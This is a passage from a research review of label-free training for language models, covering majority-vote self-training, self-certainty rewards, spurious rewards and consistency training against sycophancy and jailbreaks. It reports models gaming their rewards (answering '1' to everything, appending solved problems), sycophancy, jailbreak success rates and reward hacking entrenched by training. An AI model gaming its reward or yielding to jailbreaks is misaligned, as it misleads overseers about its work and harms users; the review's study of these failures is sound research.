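In *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) used ICM to predict how people in 13 countries answer survey questions. With ICM's labels as examples, a 70-billion-parameter model matched the majority answer 71.7% of the time, compared with 71.2% for real survey answers. Equally accurate but less coherent labels did about eight points worse, no better than no examples. This suggests that coherence helps beyond the accuracy of individual labels, at least when the labels are used in prompts.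 However, accuracy did not improve significantly for Nigeria or Russia, and it fell for Brazil. With one small model, ICM's examples made results worse on three of four datasets.

In both studies, a perfect human simulator would get full marks. The survey results also show that one model can support a different coherent set of answers for each of many groups, depending on whose views the prompt asks for. This confirms part of Farquhar and colleagues' worry that a model can represent many agents' beliefs.

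Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, trained a model to find the first wrong step in solutions to math problems, where correctness does not depend on opinion. They used joint scores for about 13 solutions at a time. Trivial labelings appeared here too, marking either the first step wrong in every solution or no step wrong in any. The researchers added a penalty that applies only when these labels make up more than about three quarters of a batch. This requires a much weaker assumption about the labels than an even split would.

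On flawed solutions to the hardest problems, the trained model found the first mistake 34% of the time. The same language model found it 19% of the time without the extra training and when judging solutions separately. Because both the training and the scoring method differed, the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from joint scoring. When choosing the best of eight solutions, the trained model averaged 60.1% across three benchmarks, against 60.0% for a version trained on human labels for each step. But nine supervised models, trained in several ways, all scored between 60.0% and 60.8%, so this test may be too coarse to show what human labels add.

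## Experiments that reinforce a model's own majority answers

ICM looks for agreement across many questions. Another approach is to have the model answer a single question several times and use its most common answer as a pseudo-label. Reinforcement learning can then reward each answer that matches the pseudo-label, which makes such answers more likely.

### What a vote adds

Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time, and its attempts are independent. The majority of five attempts is right with probability

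10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68.

Suppose a model makes five independent attempts at a question with two possible answers. If each attempt is right 60% of the time, the majority answer is right about 68% of the time, but if each attempt is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 32% of the time. With 65 attempts, these majority figures become about 95% and 5%. Training on the majority answers therefore makes the model more likely to give the right answer to questions it usually gets right, and the wrong answer to questions it usually gets wrong.

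He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out how this compounds. Fully optimising the reward from one vote would multiply the odds of the winning answer by a fixed factor, which depends on the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If the factor is 2, the answer's probability rises from 60% to 75% and then to 86%, whether or not it is correct. They proved that the probability tends to one if it rises at every step and the same answer keeps winning. Real training takes smaller steps in the same direction.

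Average accuracy does not determine whether voting will help. A model that is right 60% of the time overall may be right 90% of the time on half the questions and 30% on the other half. The majority answer from five attempts is then right 99% of the time on the first half and 16% on the second, which averages 58%, so voting lowers accuracy. The attempts are correlated here, because one wrong answer to a question makes another more likely. In the extreme case, the model always repeats its answer and voting does not change its accuracy.

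Varied mistakes have the opposite effect. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 40% and six wrong answers have 10% each. The most common answer in five attempts is then right about 60% of the time, with ties broken at random, compared with 32% when a single wrong answer has the other 60%. Researchers usually call this majority voting, although the winner may have far fewer than half the votes, as Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*.

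*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates two causes of a wrong vote. The answer the model gives most often may be wrong, or a small sample may happen to favour a different answer. Drawing more samples helps only with the second problem.

### Training on the most common answer

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, introduced test-time reinforcement learning, which trains a model on the test questions themselves without their answers. For each question:

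1. The model writes 64 solutions.
2. A program extracts the final answers and finds the most common one.
3. The program keeps 32 of the solutions and gives each a reward of 1 if its answer matches, and 0 otherwise.
4. An update makes solutions with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

The last step subtracts the question's average reward from each reward, then divides the result by the standard deviation. If 24 of the 32 solutions match the majority answer, each of them gets a weight of +0.58 and each of the other eight gets −1.73. If all 32 match, every weight is zero and the question no longer affects training. Later rounds repeat the vote with the updated model.

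The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after training. The first three benchmarks contain mathematics problems, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
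| Mistral-Nemo | 0.8 → 0 | 15.4 → 24.8 | 40.8 → 51.0 | – |

A model trained on its own majority answers can become more accurate than the votes that supplied its first labels. A 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on AMC ended more than 20 points above the accuracy of its initial votes. The votes improve along with the model, and what it learns on one question can help on another.

Zuo and colleagues also asked why training works when many votes are wrong. On AIME 2024, the initial votes were right for only 37% of questions, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. The wrong answers were so scattered that most of them also differed from the wrong pseudo-label, so they correctly received a reward of zero. The 92% figure overstates the quality of the signal, because whenever the vote is wrong, all the rewarded solutions are wrong. Also, on a question that the model gets right 5% of the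 time, a reward that is always zero would be 95% accurate and teach the model nothing.

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) examines whether the reward errors across a batch share a component, as systematic errors do, or largely cancel like random noise.

Gains were smaller on harder questions. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, they fell from 45 points on the easiest of MATH-500's five difficulty levels to 17 on the hardest. Before training, this model scored lower on the easiest level (25.9%) than on the middle one (36.3%), so difficulty cannot have been the only cause of its errors. Its solutions to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens before training, against a limit of 3,072, and 624 afterwards. Some of the gain may have come from learning to finish with a clear answer.

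### Training on certainty

Voting requires short answers that a program can compare. Zhao and colleagues' method, Intuitor, avoids this requirement by rewarding the model's certainty about each token as it writes. Their measure, self-certainty, is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from a uniform distribution over the vocabulary to the model's prediction. With a vocabulary of two tokens, a 50/50 prediction scores 0, a 90/10 prediction 0.51 and a 99/1 prediction 1.61. The score has no upper limit, so a model can always increase its reward by becoming more certain.

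Intuitor samples seven solutions to each problem and computes the self-certainty of each, then uses the same kind of within-group comparison as TTRL. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B this way on 7,500 mathematics problems and compared three rewards.

| Reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| Matching the true answer | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
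| Matching the most common answer | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% | 29.9% |
| Self-certainty | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |

Rewarding self-certainty worked almost as well on mathematics as rewarding agreement with the true answers, and it worked better on the two programming tests, which were unlike the training problems. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the self-certainty reward encourages the model to reason longer before writing code.

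A smaller model with 1.5 billion parameters improved from 0.2% to 71.1% on GSM8K after training that rewarded its own confidence. Before training, it had answered chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense, so most of this gain probably came from learning to respond in the expected way rather than learning school arithmetic.

### Confirmation bias

Classical semi-supervised learning has the same weakness. In *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) studied confirmation bias, in which a model trains on its own wrong predictions, becomes more confident in them and then resists correction. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, starting with 500 labeled images.

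Plain pseudo-labelling had an error of 52.4%, and the model became much more certain of its wrong predictions during training. Mixup, which discourages extreme confidence by training on blends of two images and their labels, reduced the error to 32.1% on its own. Including at least 16 labelled images in every batch of 100, instead of the usual one or so, reduced it to 35.1% on its own. Using both reduced it to 13.7%.

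Only mixup can be used without seed labels. Arazo and colleagues also penalised the model for putting most images in one class, on the assumption that all ten classes were equally common. Nobody knows in advance how often each number should be the answer to a set of mathematics problems, so this safeguard doesn't transfer directly.

### Agreement rises while accuracy falls

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B for matching the most common of its 32 answers to each of the 17,398 problems in the DAPO training set. At first, accuracy on other tests rose about as fast as it did with rewards based on the true answers. It peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of the final score reached with true answers, then collapsed as agreement among the model's answers jumped. By step 1,200, the model responded to every problem with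 incoherent text followed by the answer "1".

A model that always answers "1" earns the maximum reward because its answers always agree, while a model that tries to solve the problems earns less whenever its attempts differ. Shafayat and colleagues therefore expected models to learn to give a constant answer whenever that is easier than learning the task. On an easier dataset, training on majority answers kept pace with training on true answers for longer, and the collapse came only after more than two passes through the data.

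He and colleagues found the same rise and fall with five different rewards, using Qwen3-1.7B-Base. They tuned the settings of each method, but nearly all the runs eventually deteriorated. Their most stable combination lasted about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data. Each reward also had its own weaknesses:

- Rewarding the probability of the whole solution produced very short solutions, since every extra token lowers the product.
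- Rewarding low average entropy produced repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict.
- Rewarding self-certainty or the most common answer led to a slower decline.

Zhao and colleagues saw no such exploitation when the model being trained produced the certainty scores, but *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) reports that longer training with Intuitor makes reasoning worse. In one example, self-certainty rose from 93.74 at the best checkpoint to 101.60 at the last, but the final answer was wrong.

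Reinforcing a model's initial top answer to each question does not explain why it would give the same answer to all of them. In He and colleagues' runs on 25 single problems, with an entropy reward, training changed whether the top answer was correct in only three cases. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) attributes the wider collapse to coupling between problems, in which an update for one problem also shifts the answers to others. Removing the direction the problems shared prevented collapse entirely, and restoring it brought collapse back. The effect grew with the size of the training set and with the original model's entropy.

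The number of training problems made a similar difference in He and colleagues' experiments. Over 600 steps, training remained stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. With few problems, the model soon gives the same answer each time it attempts a given problem, and the updates stop. This probably helps explain why TTRL, which trains on small test sets, avoided collapse.

### Remedies, and the labels they need

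Early stopping worked well for Shafayat and colleagues, but it requires true labels. They held out 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems, and stopped training when accuracy on those problems peaked. That point was also close to the best one for the other tests. Without labels, a sudden jump in agreement could be used to detect collapse, since the two occurred together, but this method might miss a slow decline.

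He et al. propose the step at which a model collapses as a measure of how much it would gain from training on true answers. They call this measure label-free, but they define collapse as the point where reward accuracy, which is measured against true answers, falls below 1%.

Shafayat and colleagues took majority votes from the original model once, before training, and used them as pseudo-labels throughout. This needed no true labels, stabilised training and gave similar accuracy, but any pseudo-label that starts out wrong stays wrong. Freezing the model that supplies the reward can also backfire when the reward is a score for free text. When Zhao and colleagues used the original model to score certainty, the model in training learned within about 100 steps to append an already solved problem to its answer, and its score rose while its accuracy collapsed.

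Arazo and colleagues describe a compromise from the classical literature, which takes pseudo-labels from a slowly updated copy of the model. If each update moves the copy 1% of the way towards the current model, the copy's starting weights still make up 37% of it after 100 updates. This delays the feedback but doesn't remove it, because if the model settles on one answer, the copy will eventually settle on it too. Updating the copy requires no true labels, but without them there is no direct way to tell which updating speed works best.

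Another method, Co-Reward, rewards agreement across reworded questions. As He and colleagues summarise it, a solution earns one reward for matching the most common answer to the original question and another for matching the most common answer to a paraphrase. The method needs faithful paraphrases but no true labels. It penalises answers that depend on the wording, but a model that always answers "1" would still earn both rewards.

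Shafayat and colleagues also tried training only on the easiest third of the problems. They chose these either by the original model's true accuracy or, without labels, by how often its most common answer appeared. Both versions avoided collapse over three passes through the data and matched training with true answers on the full set. Agreement among the model's answers quickly rose to about 90%, which left the model little to gain by exploiting the reward, but they warned that longer training might still cause collapse. Choosing questions by agreement also favours any question to which the model consistently gives the same wrong answer, and it leaves out the hard questions people most need help with.

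More recent methods try to catch wrong majority answers. *Dual Consensus* (2026) has the model temporarily unlearn its dominant answer and explore others before a second stage of voting, without using labels. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checks popular answers with external tools, and *JURY-RL* (2026) uses a proof checker to make the final decision. Tools and proof checkers can stop a popular mistake from gaining votes each round, but only for work that a program can verify.

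### When random rewards also raise scores

A rise in accuracy does not prove that the model learned anything from the votes. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several rewards, including some that carried no useful information. The table shows the change in the model's MATH-500 score in percentage points. The last column uses the same final scores but calculates the change from a higher starting score found in other evaluations.

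| What earned a reward | Gain from 49.4% | Gain from 64.3% |
|---|---|---|
| The true answer | +29.1 | +14.2 |
| The original model's most common answer | +27.1 | +12.2 |
| A wrong answer that had won the vote | +24.1 | +9.2 |
| A coin toss | +21.4 | +6.5 |
| Any answer in the required box | +13.8 | −1.1 |

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argued that papers on this kind of training should at least beat what the original model can do with a standard prompt. Graphcore Research's summary of *Spurious Rewards* gives a higher starting score, 64.3%. Differences in prompts make the comparison rough, but they could account for more than half of the apparent gain from random rewards. Measured from the higher starting score, TTRL's gain for the same model would shrink from 36.7 points to 19.1.

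Researchers disagree about why random rewards help at all. Shao and colleagues noticed that the model often wrote Python code while reasoning, although it could not run the code. It did so in 65% of its solutions before training, and in about 90% or more after training with any of the spurious rewards. Solutions with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for those without it. If accuracy within each group had stayed the same, using code every time would have raised the score by only 11.5 points. The increase in code use therefore explains at most about half of the reported gain from random rewards, unless the code also improved.

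A later version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes the effect to clipping, which limits how much a single update can change a token's probability. The effects of random rewards would otherwise tend to cancel out, but clipping introduces a bias that strengthens the model's existing tendencies.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains to contamination, meaning that the model had seen test problems in pretraining. According to the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026), Qwen2.5-Math-7B could fill in the rest of 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a clean benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. But other researchers have found gains from random rewards in models outside the Qwen family and consider the clipping bias too small to explain them, so the review treats the question as open.

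Shao and colleagues found that Llama and OLMo models either gained little from spurious rewards or got worse. They also reran TTRL and found that it worked consistently on Qwen models but often failed on others. But Zuo and colleagues reported gains for Llama and Mistral models, so the results may depend on the training setup. Qwen2.5-Math-7B did clearly better on AIME 2025, whose questions postdate the models' training data, when the rewards were based on true answers than with the other rewards.

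Given these results, any claim about voting needs a comparison with random rewards. On MATH-500, rewarding the most common answer raised accuracy by only 5.7 points more than rewarding answers at random. Similarly, He and colleagues found that training on 32 problems whose initial votes were almost all wrong still improved accuracy on two other tests. There is better evidence that Intuitor's reward matters, since random rewards made training collapse in Zhao and colleagues' comparison.

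*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses random rewards to test what a model can already do. Models from early in pretraining barely improved with either true or random rewards. Models from later in pretraining improved with true rewards but still gained little from random ones. Some runs with random rewards reached high accuracy, but only with models from mid-training. As with ICM, a label-free gain on a familiar benchmark may therefore reflect a skill that was already easy to elicit.

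## Experiments that train for the same answer under rewording

Consistency training penalises a model for giving different answers to different versions of a question, whereas majority voting compares its answers to a single version. Consistency training works very well in image classification because the designer knows which changes to an image preserve its label and has a few labelled images to show what the stable answer should be.

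### How it works on photographs

Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020), in *FixMatch*, combined consistency training with pseudo-labelling. Each training step uses 64 labelled photographs and 448 unlabelled ones. For each unlabelled photograph:

1. The program makes a weakly altered version, shifting the picture by up to an eighth of its width or height and mirroring it half the time.
2. The model predicts the class of this version. If its highest probability is at least 0.95, that class becomes the pseudo-label. Otherwise the photograph has no effect on this step.
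3. The program makes a strongly altered version, with heavy distortions and part of the picture blanked out.
4. Training pushes the model's prediction for the strongly altered version towards the pseudo-label.

Suppose the model gives "ship" a probability of 0.97 on the weak version and 0.40 on the strong one. The loss for this photograph is −ln 0.40 ≈ 0.92, and reducing it teaches the model to recognise the ship under distortion. If the probability on the weak version were 0.90 instead, the photograph would contribute nothing to the loss.

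On CIFAR-10, FixMatch reached 94.9% accuracy with 250 labels, while plain pseudo-labelling reached about 50%. With 40 labels, FixMatch averaged 88.6%. It needed the two alterations to differ in strength. When the pseudo-labels came from strongly altered photographs, training diverged early. When both versions were only weakly altered, accuracy peaked at 45% and then fell to 12%, close to the 10% expected from random guessing.

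The method depends on the designer knowing which changes to an image preserve its label. Mirroring preserves the label of a ship but not of a 2, and Sohn and colleagues left it out for the house-number digits of SVHN. To make that choice, the designer needs to know what kind of thing the labels describe, but not the label of any particular photograph.

A model that labels every image "ship" is also consistent, so the seed labels have to teach it to tell the classes apart. With only one label per class, accuracy depended heavily on which examples were labelled. Median accuracy was 78% when the ten labelled photographs were typical of their classes, but training on ten outliers gave 10%.

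### Rewording questions

Paraphrase is the natural counterpart for text, and Xie and colleagues had used it successfully on film reviews with 20 labeled examples. Burns and colleagues found no such benefit in weak-to-strong training. They had the student model itself rephrase each input, and they tested the consistency loss on only some of their language datasets.

The reason is probably not that models already answer consistently. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) paraphrased factual and mathematical questions for 13 models. Average accuracy changed only modestly, but individual answers often flipped between right and wrong, with mismatch rates of more than 23% in the worst cases. The models frequently answered at least one wording correctly, so there was knowledge for a consistency method to bring out.

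The teacher's errors are a more likely explanation. A teacher that takes sarcasm literally will usually mislabel both a sarcastic review and its paraphrase, so the review lacks the correctly labelled neighbours that expansion requires. Paraphrases may also change the text too little, more like FixMatch's small shifts than its heavy distortions. Burns and colleagues did not test either explanation.

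Other experiments with rewording have had mixed results. *Prompt Consistency for Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2022) reported that training a three-billion-parameter model, without labels, to give the same answer to differently worded prompts raised its accuracy by about 10 points on RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) found that rewarding only agreement improved accuracy on trivia questions for a system that looks up documents, though the system became consistently wrong on some inputs.

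Two experiments from 2026, however, showed no clear benefit from adding a consistency loss. *Why Agent Caching Fails and How to Fix It* (2026) added one to a classifier of user requests, and accuracy went from 91.6% to 90.9%, a difference within the noise. Its alterations to the requests were crude, such as swapping or deleting words. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) trained robots to follow paraphrased instructions, using the correct actions as targets. Adding an explicit consistency term to that training made no measurable difference.

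*Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) trained a model that answers questions about medical images to give the same answer when a question is paraphrased. With only the consistency loss, the model again found the trivial solution and answered "Yes" to every question. Adding a second loss based on correct answers fixed this. That loss plays the same role as the seed labels in FixMatch.

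Even without such a collapse, consistency is an unreliable guide to accuracy. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) measured how often models gave the same answer to paraphrases of a question. The correlation between consistency and accuracy was 0.79 among larger models but −0.51 among smaller ones, possibly because the weakest models repeated the same wrong answer whatever the wording.

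### Ignoring a hint

A second line of work adds something to the prompt that shouldn't affect the answer. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees and colleagues, 2024) begins with sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user even when the user is wrong. In bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), the model first answers a question with no hint in the prompt. The researchers then add a hint, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is B, choosing the suggested option at random. Finally, they fine-tune the model to give its original response to the altered prompt, which they can do without knowing whether that response is correct.

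They trained GPT-3.5 on about 10,000 such examples, mixed with an equal number of ordinary instructions. Most rows of the table show, in percentage points, how much more often the model gave a particular wrong answer when the prompt pointed to it. The rows for "Are you sure?" and the order of options show how often it changed its answer. They trained the control model on its own responses to prompts without hints.

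| Influence on the answer | Before | Control | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (used in training) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| Prompt contains a wrongly answered example | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| Prompt contains an argument for a wrong answer | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Order of the two options | 51 | 48 | 49 |
| Average of the eight influences not used in training | 43 | 38 | 27 |

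Training the model to disregard a user's suggestion therefore also reduced the influence of several other kinds of hint, by more than self-training alone did. But it barely changed the influence of option order, and it did not make the model more consistent under paraphrase. Across ten wordings of a question, the entropy of the model's answers was 1.01 bits before training and 1.10 bits afterwards, the same as for the control.

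The side effects were small but measurable. Accuracy on prompts without hints fell from 62.9% to 61.5%, and the control's fell slightly more. On tasks that required repeating a user's mistakes, accuracy dropped from 52.4% to 45.0%.

In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) extended the method to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse. The clean prompt is the harmful request alone, and the altered prompt wraps it in a role-play or similar disguise. They compared BCT with activation consistency training (ACT), which trains the model so that its internal activations on the altered prompt match those on the clean one, over the text that both prompts end with.

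BCT and ACT reduced sycophancy about equally well in Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but BCT was much better at preventing jailbreaks. In Gemini 2.5 Flash, it cut the attack success rate on one benchmark from 67.8% to 2.9%. Averaged over two benchmarks, attacks succeeded 5.7% of the time after BCT and 38.1% after ACT.

BCT also made Gemini more likely to refuse harmless requests that look harmful. Gemini answered 75.5% of these after BCT, compared with 88.3% after ACT. Irpan and colleagues attributed part of this to how they selected the final model, and expected mixing in examples of harmless requests to help.

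The choice of training responses also affects how much ability the model loses. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) computed the loss on responses the model generated during training, instead of on a fixed set collected beforehand. Sycophancy fell from 15.4% to 8.1%, compared with 11.2% for the fixed set. Using responses generated during training also largely avoided losses of ability such as a 28-point drop on the MATH-500 mathematics benchmark.

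### When the hint is right

These experiments enforce the rule that a user's opinion should not change what the model says about a factual question. People can state this rule without knowing any of the answers. But it is only approximately right, since a user's opinion can be evidence. The evaluations in 2024 and 2025 used only hints that named a wrong answer, so they could not measure any harm from ignoring correct hints.

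Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, filled this gap with two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They compared BCT, ACT and two newer variants, one that matches attention patterns and one that uses reinforcement learning. They took questions that a model got wrong without a hint and added either the correct answer or another wrong answer as a hint. Before training, the models followed each kind of hint more than half the time. Training reduced how often they followed correct and wrong hints by nearly the same amount, with differences between −2 and +7 percentage points across the four methods.

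Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how often users are right. Suppose a model answers 70% of questions correctly without a hint, 50% when the user suggests a wrong answer and 85% when the user suggests the right one. A model that ignores every suggestion scores 70% in all three cases. If users' suggestions are right more than 57% of the time, ignoring them lowers overall accuracy. The trade should be more worthwhile for a model that knows far more than its users, except where the user has information the model lacks.

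Using true labels to build the training targets still did not make the training favour good hints over bad ones. In one variant of BCT, Gupta and colleagues kept correct targets, replaced wrong ones when the hint was right, and discarded the remaining examples. Both good and bad hints lost less influence than under ordinary BCT.

The effect also depended on where the hint appeared in the prompt. All the training hints came before the question. When the same hints came at the very end of the prompt, ACT and the attention method removed less than a tenth of the models' tendency to follow wrong hints. Spreading the training hints over four positions made BCT work for hints at the end too, but on Llama it halved the benefit for hints at the beginning.

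After training, the models still had the mechanism that makes them follow hints. Gupta and colleagues found a few attention heads (components that move information between parts of a prompt) that carry a hint to the answer. Resetting these heads to their values on the clean prompt corrected 60% to 91% of the remaining hint-induced errors, while resetting random heads corrected at most 12%.

A behaviour that is right under one kind of pressure can be wrong under another. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, used BCT to keep a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model calm when users repeatedly rejected its answers. Its average frustration score fell from 4.50 to 0.54 on a ten-point scale, but the success rate of harmful requests rose from 49% to 87%, apparently because the model had learned to keep engaging under pressure when it should have refused.

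### Errors that both versions share

In BCT and ACT, the model's behaviour on the clean prompt replaces the seed labels. If a model answers the clean prompt with the false claim that red enrages bulls, training teaches it to repeat that claim when a user objects. Consistency training can raise accuracy on altered prompts to the level on clean ones, but nothing in the objective pushes it higher.

Irpan and colleagues guarded against this in the jailbreak experiments by keeping only requests that the model refused when they were not disguised. That filter works because people can easily tell a refusal from compliance, but there is no comparable filter for correctness when nobody can grade the answers.

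Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested consistency training on models that already behaved badly. They fine-tuned open models to misbehave in particular ways, then applied several consistency methods. In models that already tended to confirm users' wrong answers to arithmetic problems, ACT raised the rate of sycophancy by 18.8 percentage points on average. BCT raised it by 10.0 points, but the direction of the effect varied too much between runs to rule out chance. Africa and Mani attributed the conflict with the 2025 results to the models' starting behaviour, since Irpan and colleagues' models usually behaved well on clean prompts, while their own were often sycophantic even on those prompts.

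The same methods reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, by 55.2 points with ACT and 48.5 with BCT. Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training suppresses misbehaviour that changes with the prompt and strengthens misbehaviour that stays the same across prompts. Part of the improvement may come simply from fine-tuning models on their own outputs, which reduced reward hacking by 7.1 points on average without any consistency step.

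Consistency training needs a version of the prompt without the influence, and some influences can't be removed. Multiple-choice options always come in some order, so Chua and colleagues had no target for training away the effect of order with BCT. If a prompt states the supervisor's opinion, as in Burns and colleagues' test of easy imitation, researchers can delete the remark and train the model to give the same answer with the remark as without it. But a human simulator that infers the supervisor's opinion from the question itself already gives the same answer either way, so the training leaves it unchanged.

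## Stress tests with misleading features, skewed data and unanswerable questions

Consistency training can remove an influence only if its designers have noticed it and can write a prompt without it. In February 2026, Canavan and colleagues tested what happens to label-free methods when the data contain difficulties nobody has noticed. In the usual benchmarks, truth is the most prominent feature, the classes are balanced, and every question has an answer. Each test removes one of these conveniences.

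### What the methods had to work with

Each test provided a pretrained Llama 3.1 model, hard examples without labels, and much easier examples with labels. The easy examples were statements about which of two numbers is larger. During training, the methods could not use information about misleading features, the share of true examples, or which questions had answers. The model also had to judge each statement without first writing out its reasoning.

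| Method | How it scores a statement | Labels it trains on |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | Compares the model's probabilities for the two possible answers | None |
| Prompt with random labels | Does the same after showing randomly labelled examples | None |
| Bootstrapped prompt | Does the same after showing examples that the model labelled in an earlier round | None |
| CCS probe | Reads activations along a direction that gives opposite, confident answers to a statement's two versions | None |
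| PCA probe | Reads activations along the direction in which the two versions differ most | None |
| Easy-label probe | Reads activations along a direction learned from the number comparisons | Easy only |
| Ceilings (a prompt and a probe) | Use true labels for the hard examples | Hard |

The researchers used true labels to decide which side of each unsupervised probe meant "true". They also used them to choose which layer of the model to probe, based on how well CCS did on ordinary maths problems. The probes' results are therefore somewhat better than a user without labels could expect.

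Unsupervised methods can look very good on standard datasets. Shrivastava and colleagues found that an unsupervised probe inspired by ICM did about as well as CCS and often nearly matched a probe trained on true labels.

### Features more prominent than the truth

In the first test, the eight-billion-parameter model had to pick which of two solutions to a school maths problem was correct. The researchers then attached an irrelevant feature to one of the solutions, chosen at random.

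| Added feature | What changed | Effect on the accuracy of most methods |
|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | The prompt mentions that a professor gave the same answer as this solution | Fell by more than 10 percentage points |
| Punctuation | The solution has extra exclamation marks, question marks and full stops | Stayed within 5 points |
| Tense | The solution is in the past or future tense | Stayed within 2 points |

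The professor's opinion misled the methods most, although none of the three features indicated which solution was right. If any extra pattern were enough to mislead the methods, all three features should have done similar harm. Canavan and colleagues suggested that the opinion did the most harm because it is the most salient to the model.

The second test used political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Each statement had labels for factual correctness and political leaning, which were uncorrelated. With a prompt about whether the statement was left-wing, every method's answers matched political leaning better than factual correctness, as they should. With a prompt about whether the statement was factually correct, this was still true of every method except ensembles of PCA probes. A model of this size may not know many of the facts, which would make its answers inaccurate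 but would not by itself make them follow political leaning.

Comments from news sites gave a similar result. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, the answers matched its toxicity about as closely as its explicitness, or more closely. Only bootstrapped prompting avoided this.

These two tests are the best evidence that salience is the cause, because the model, method and texts stayed the same and only the question changed. The methods did well when the question was about the more prominent concept and badly when it was about the other one. Farquhar and colleagues had found in 2023 that unsupervised probes pick up the most prominent feature, but they had planted their distractors in the prompts. In these tests, political leaning and toxicity were already in the texts.

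Canavan and colleagues inferred how salient each feature was from the same results that salience is supposed to explain, which weakens the explanation. A separate measurement, such as how much of the variation in the model's activations each feature accounts for, would strengthen the argument. The professor's remark also differs from the other additions because professors are usually right about school maths. The model had no evidence that this one was right only half the time, so some of the lost accuracy may come from reasonable reliance on the professor.

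In classical terms, the statements formed groups, but the most prominent groups did not match the intended classes. Seed labels would have revealed the problem quickly. Political leaning and correctness were uncorrelated, so about half the statements in a random, correctly labelled sample would have contradicted a grouping by political leaning.

### Training sets with one kind of answer

Training data for finding rare failures will consist almost entirely of acceptable examples. Canavan and colleagues measured the effect with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. Suppose three safe programs, the positives, score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two malicious ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The safe program scores higher in five of the six pairs, so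 the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random scores give about 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. A value near 0 means the scores rank the examples well but in reverse.

There is a mathematical reason to expect trouble for CCS and PCA probes. The trouble comes from subtracting the average activation of the "yes" versions and of the "no" versions. Suppose that along some direction, an activation is +1 when the answer given is right and −1 when it is wrong. If a share x of the claims are correct, the "yes" versions average 2x − 1 along this direction. Subtracting that average leaves a variance of

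1 − (2x − 1)² = 4x(1 − x).

| Share of correct claims | Variance left along the truth direction |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 90% | 0.36 |
| 99% | 0.04 |
| 100% | 0 |

Skewed data therefore make truth less prominent even if no other feature changes. If 99% of the claims share the same truth value, a feature that splits the examples evenly could be only a fifth as strong as truth and still account for about as much variation. The formula is symmetrical, so training on only wrong claims should do as much harm as training on only correct ones.

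The maths problems did not follow this pattern. CCS and PCA probes did much worse when trained only on correct solutions than when trained on balanced data, as expected. But when trained only on wrong solutions, they did about as well as with balanced data, or better, which Canavan and colleagues called surprising. One possible explanation is that the model represents some wrong solutions as much more plausible than others, so its activations still vary along the truth direction even though every solution is wrong. Correct solutions may vary less in plausibility.

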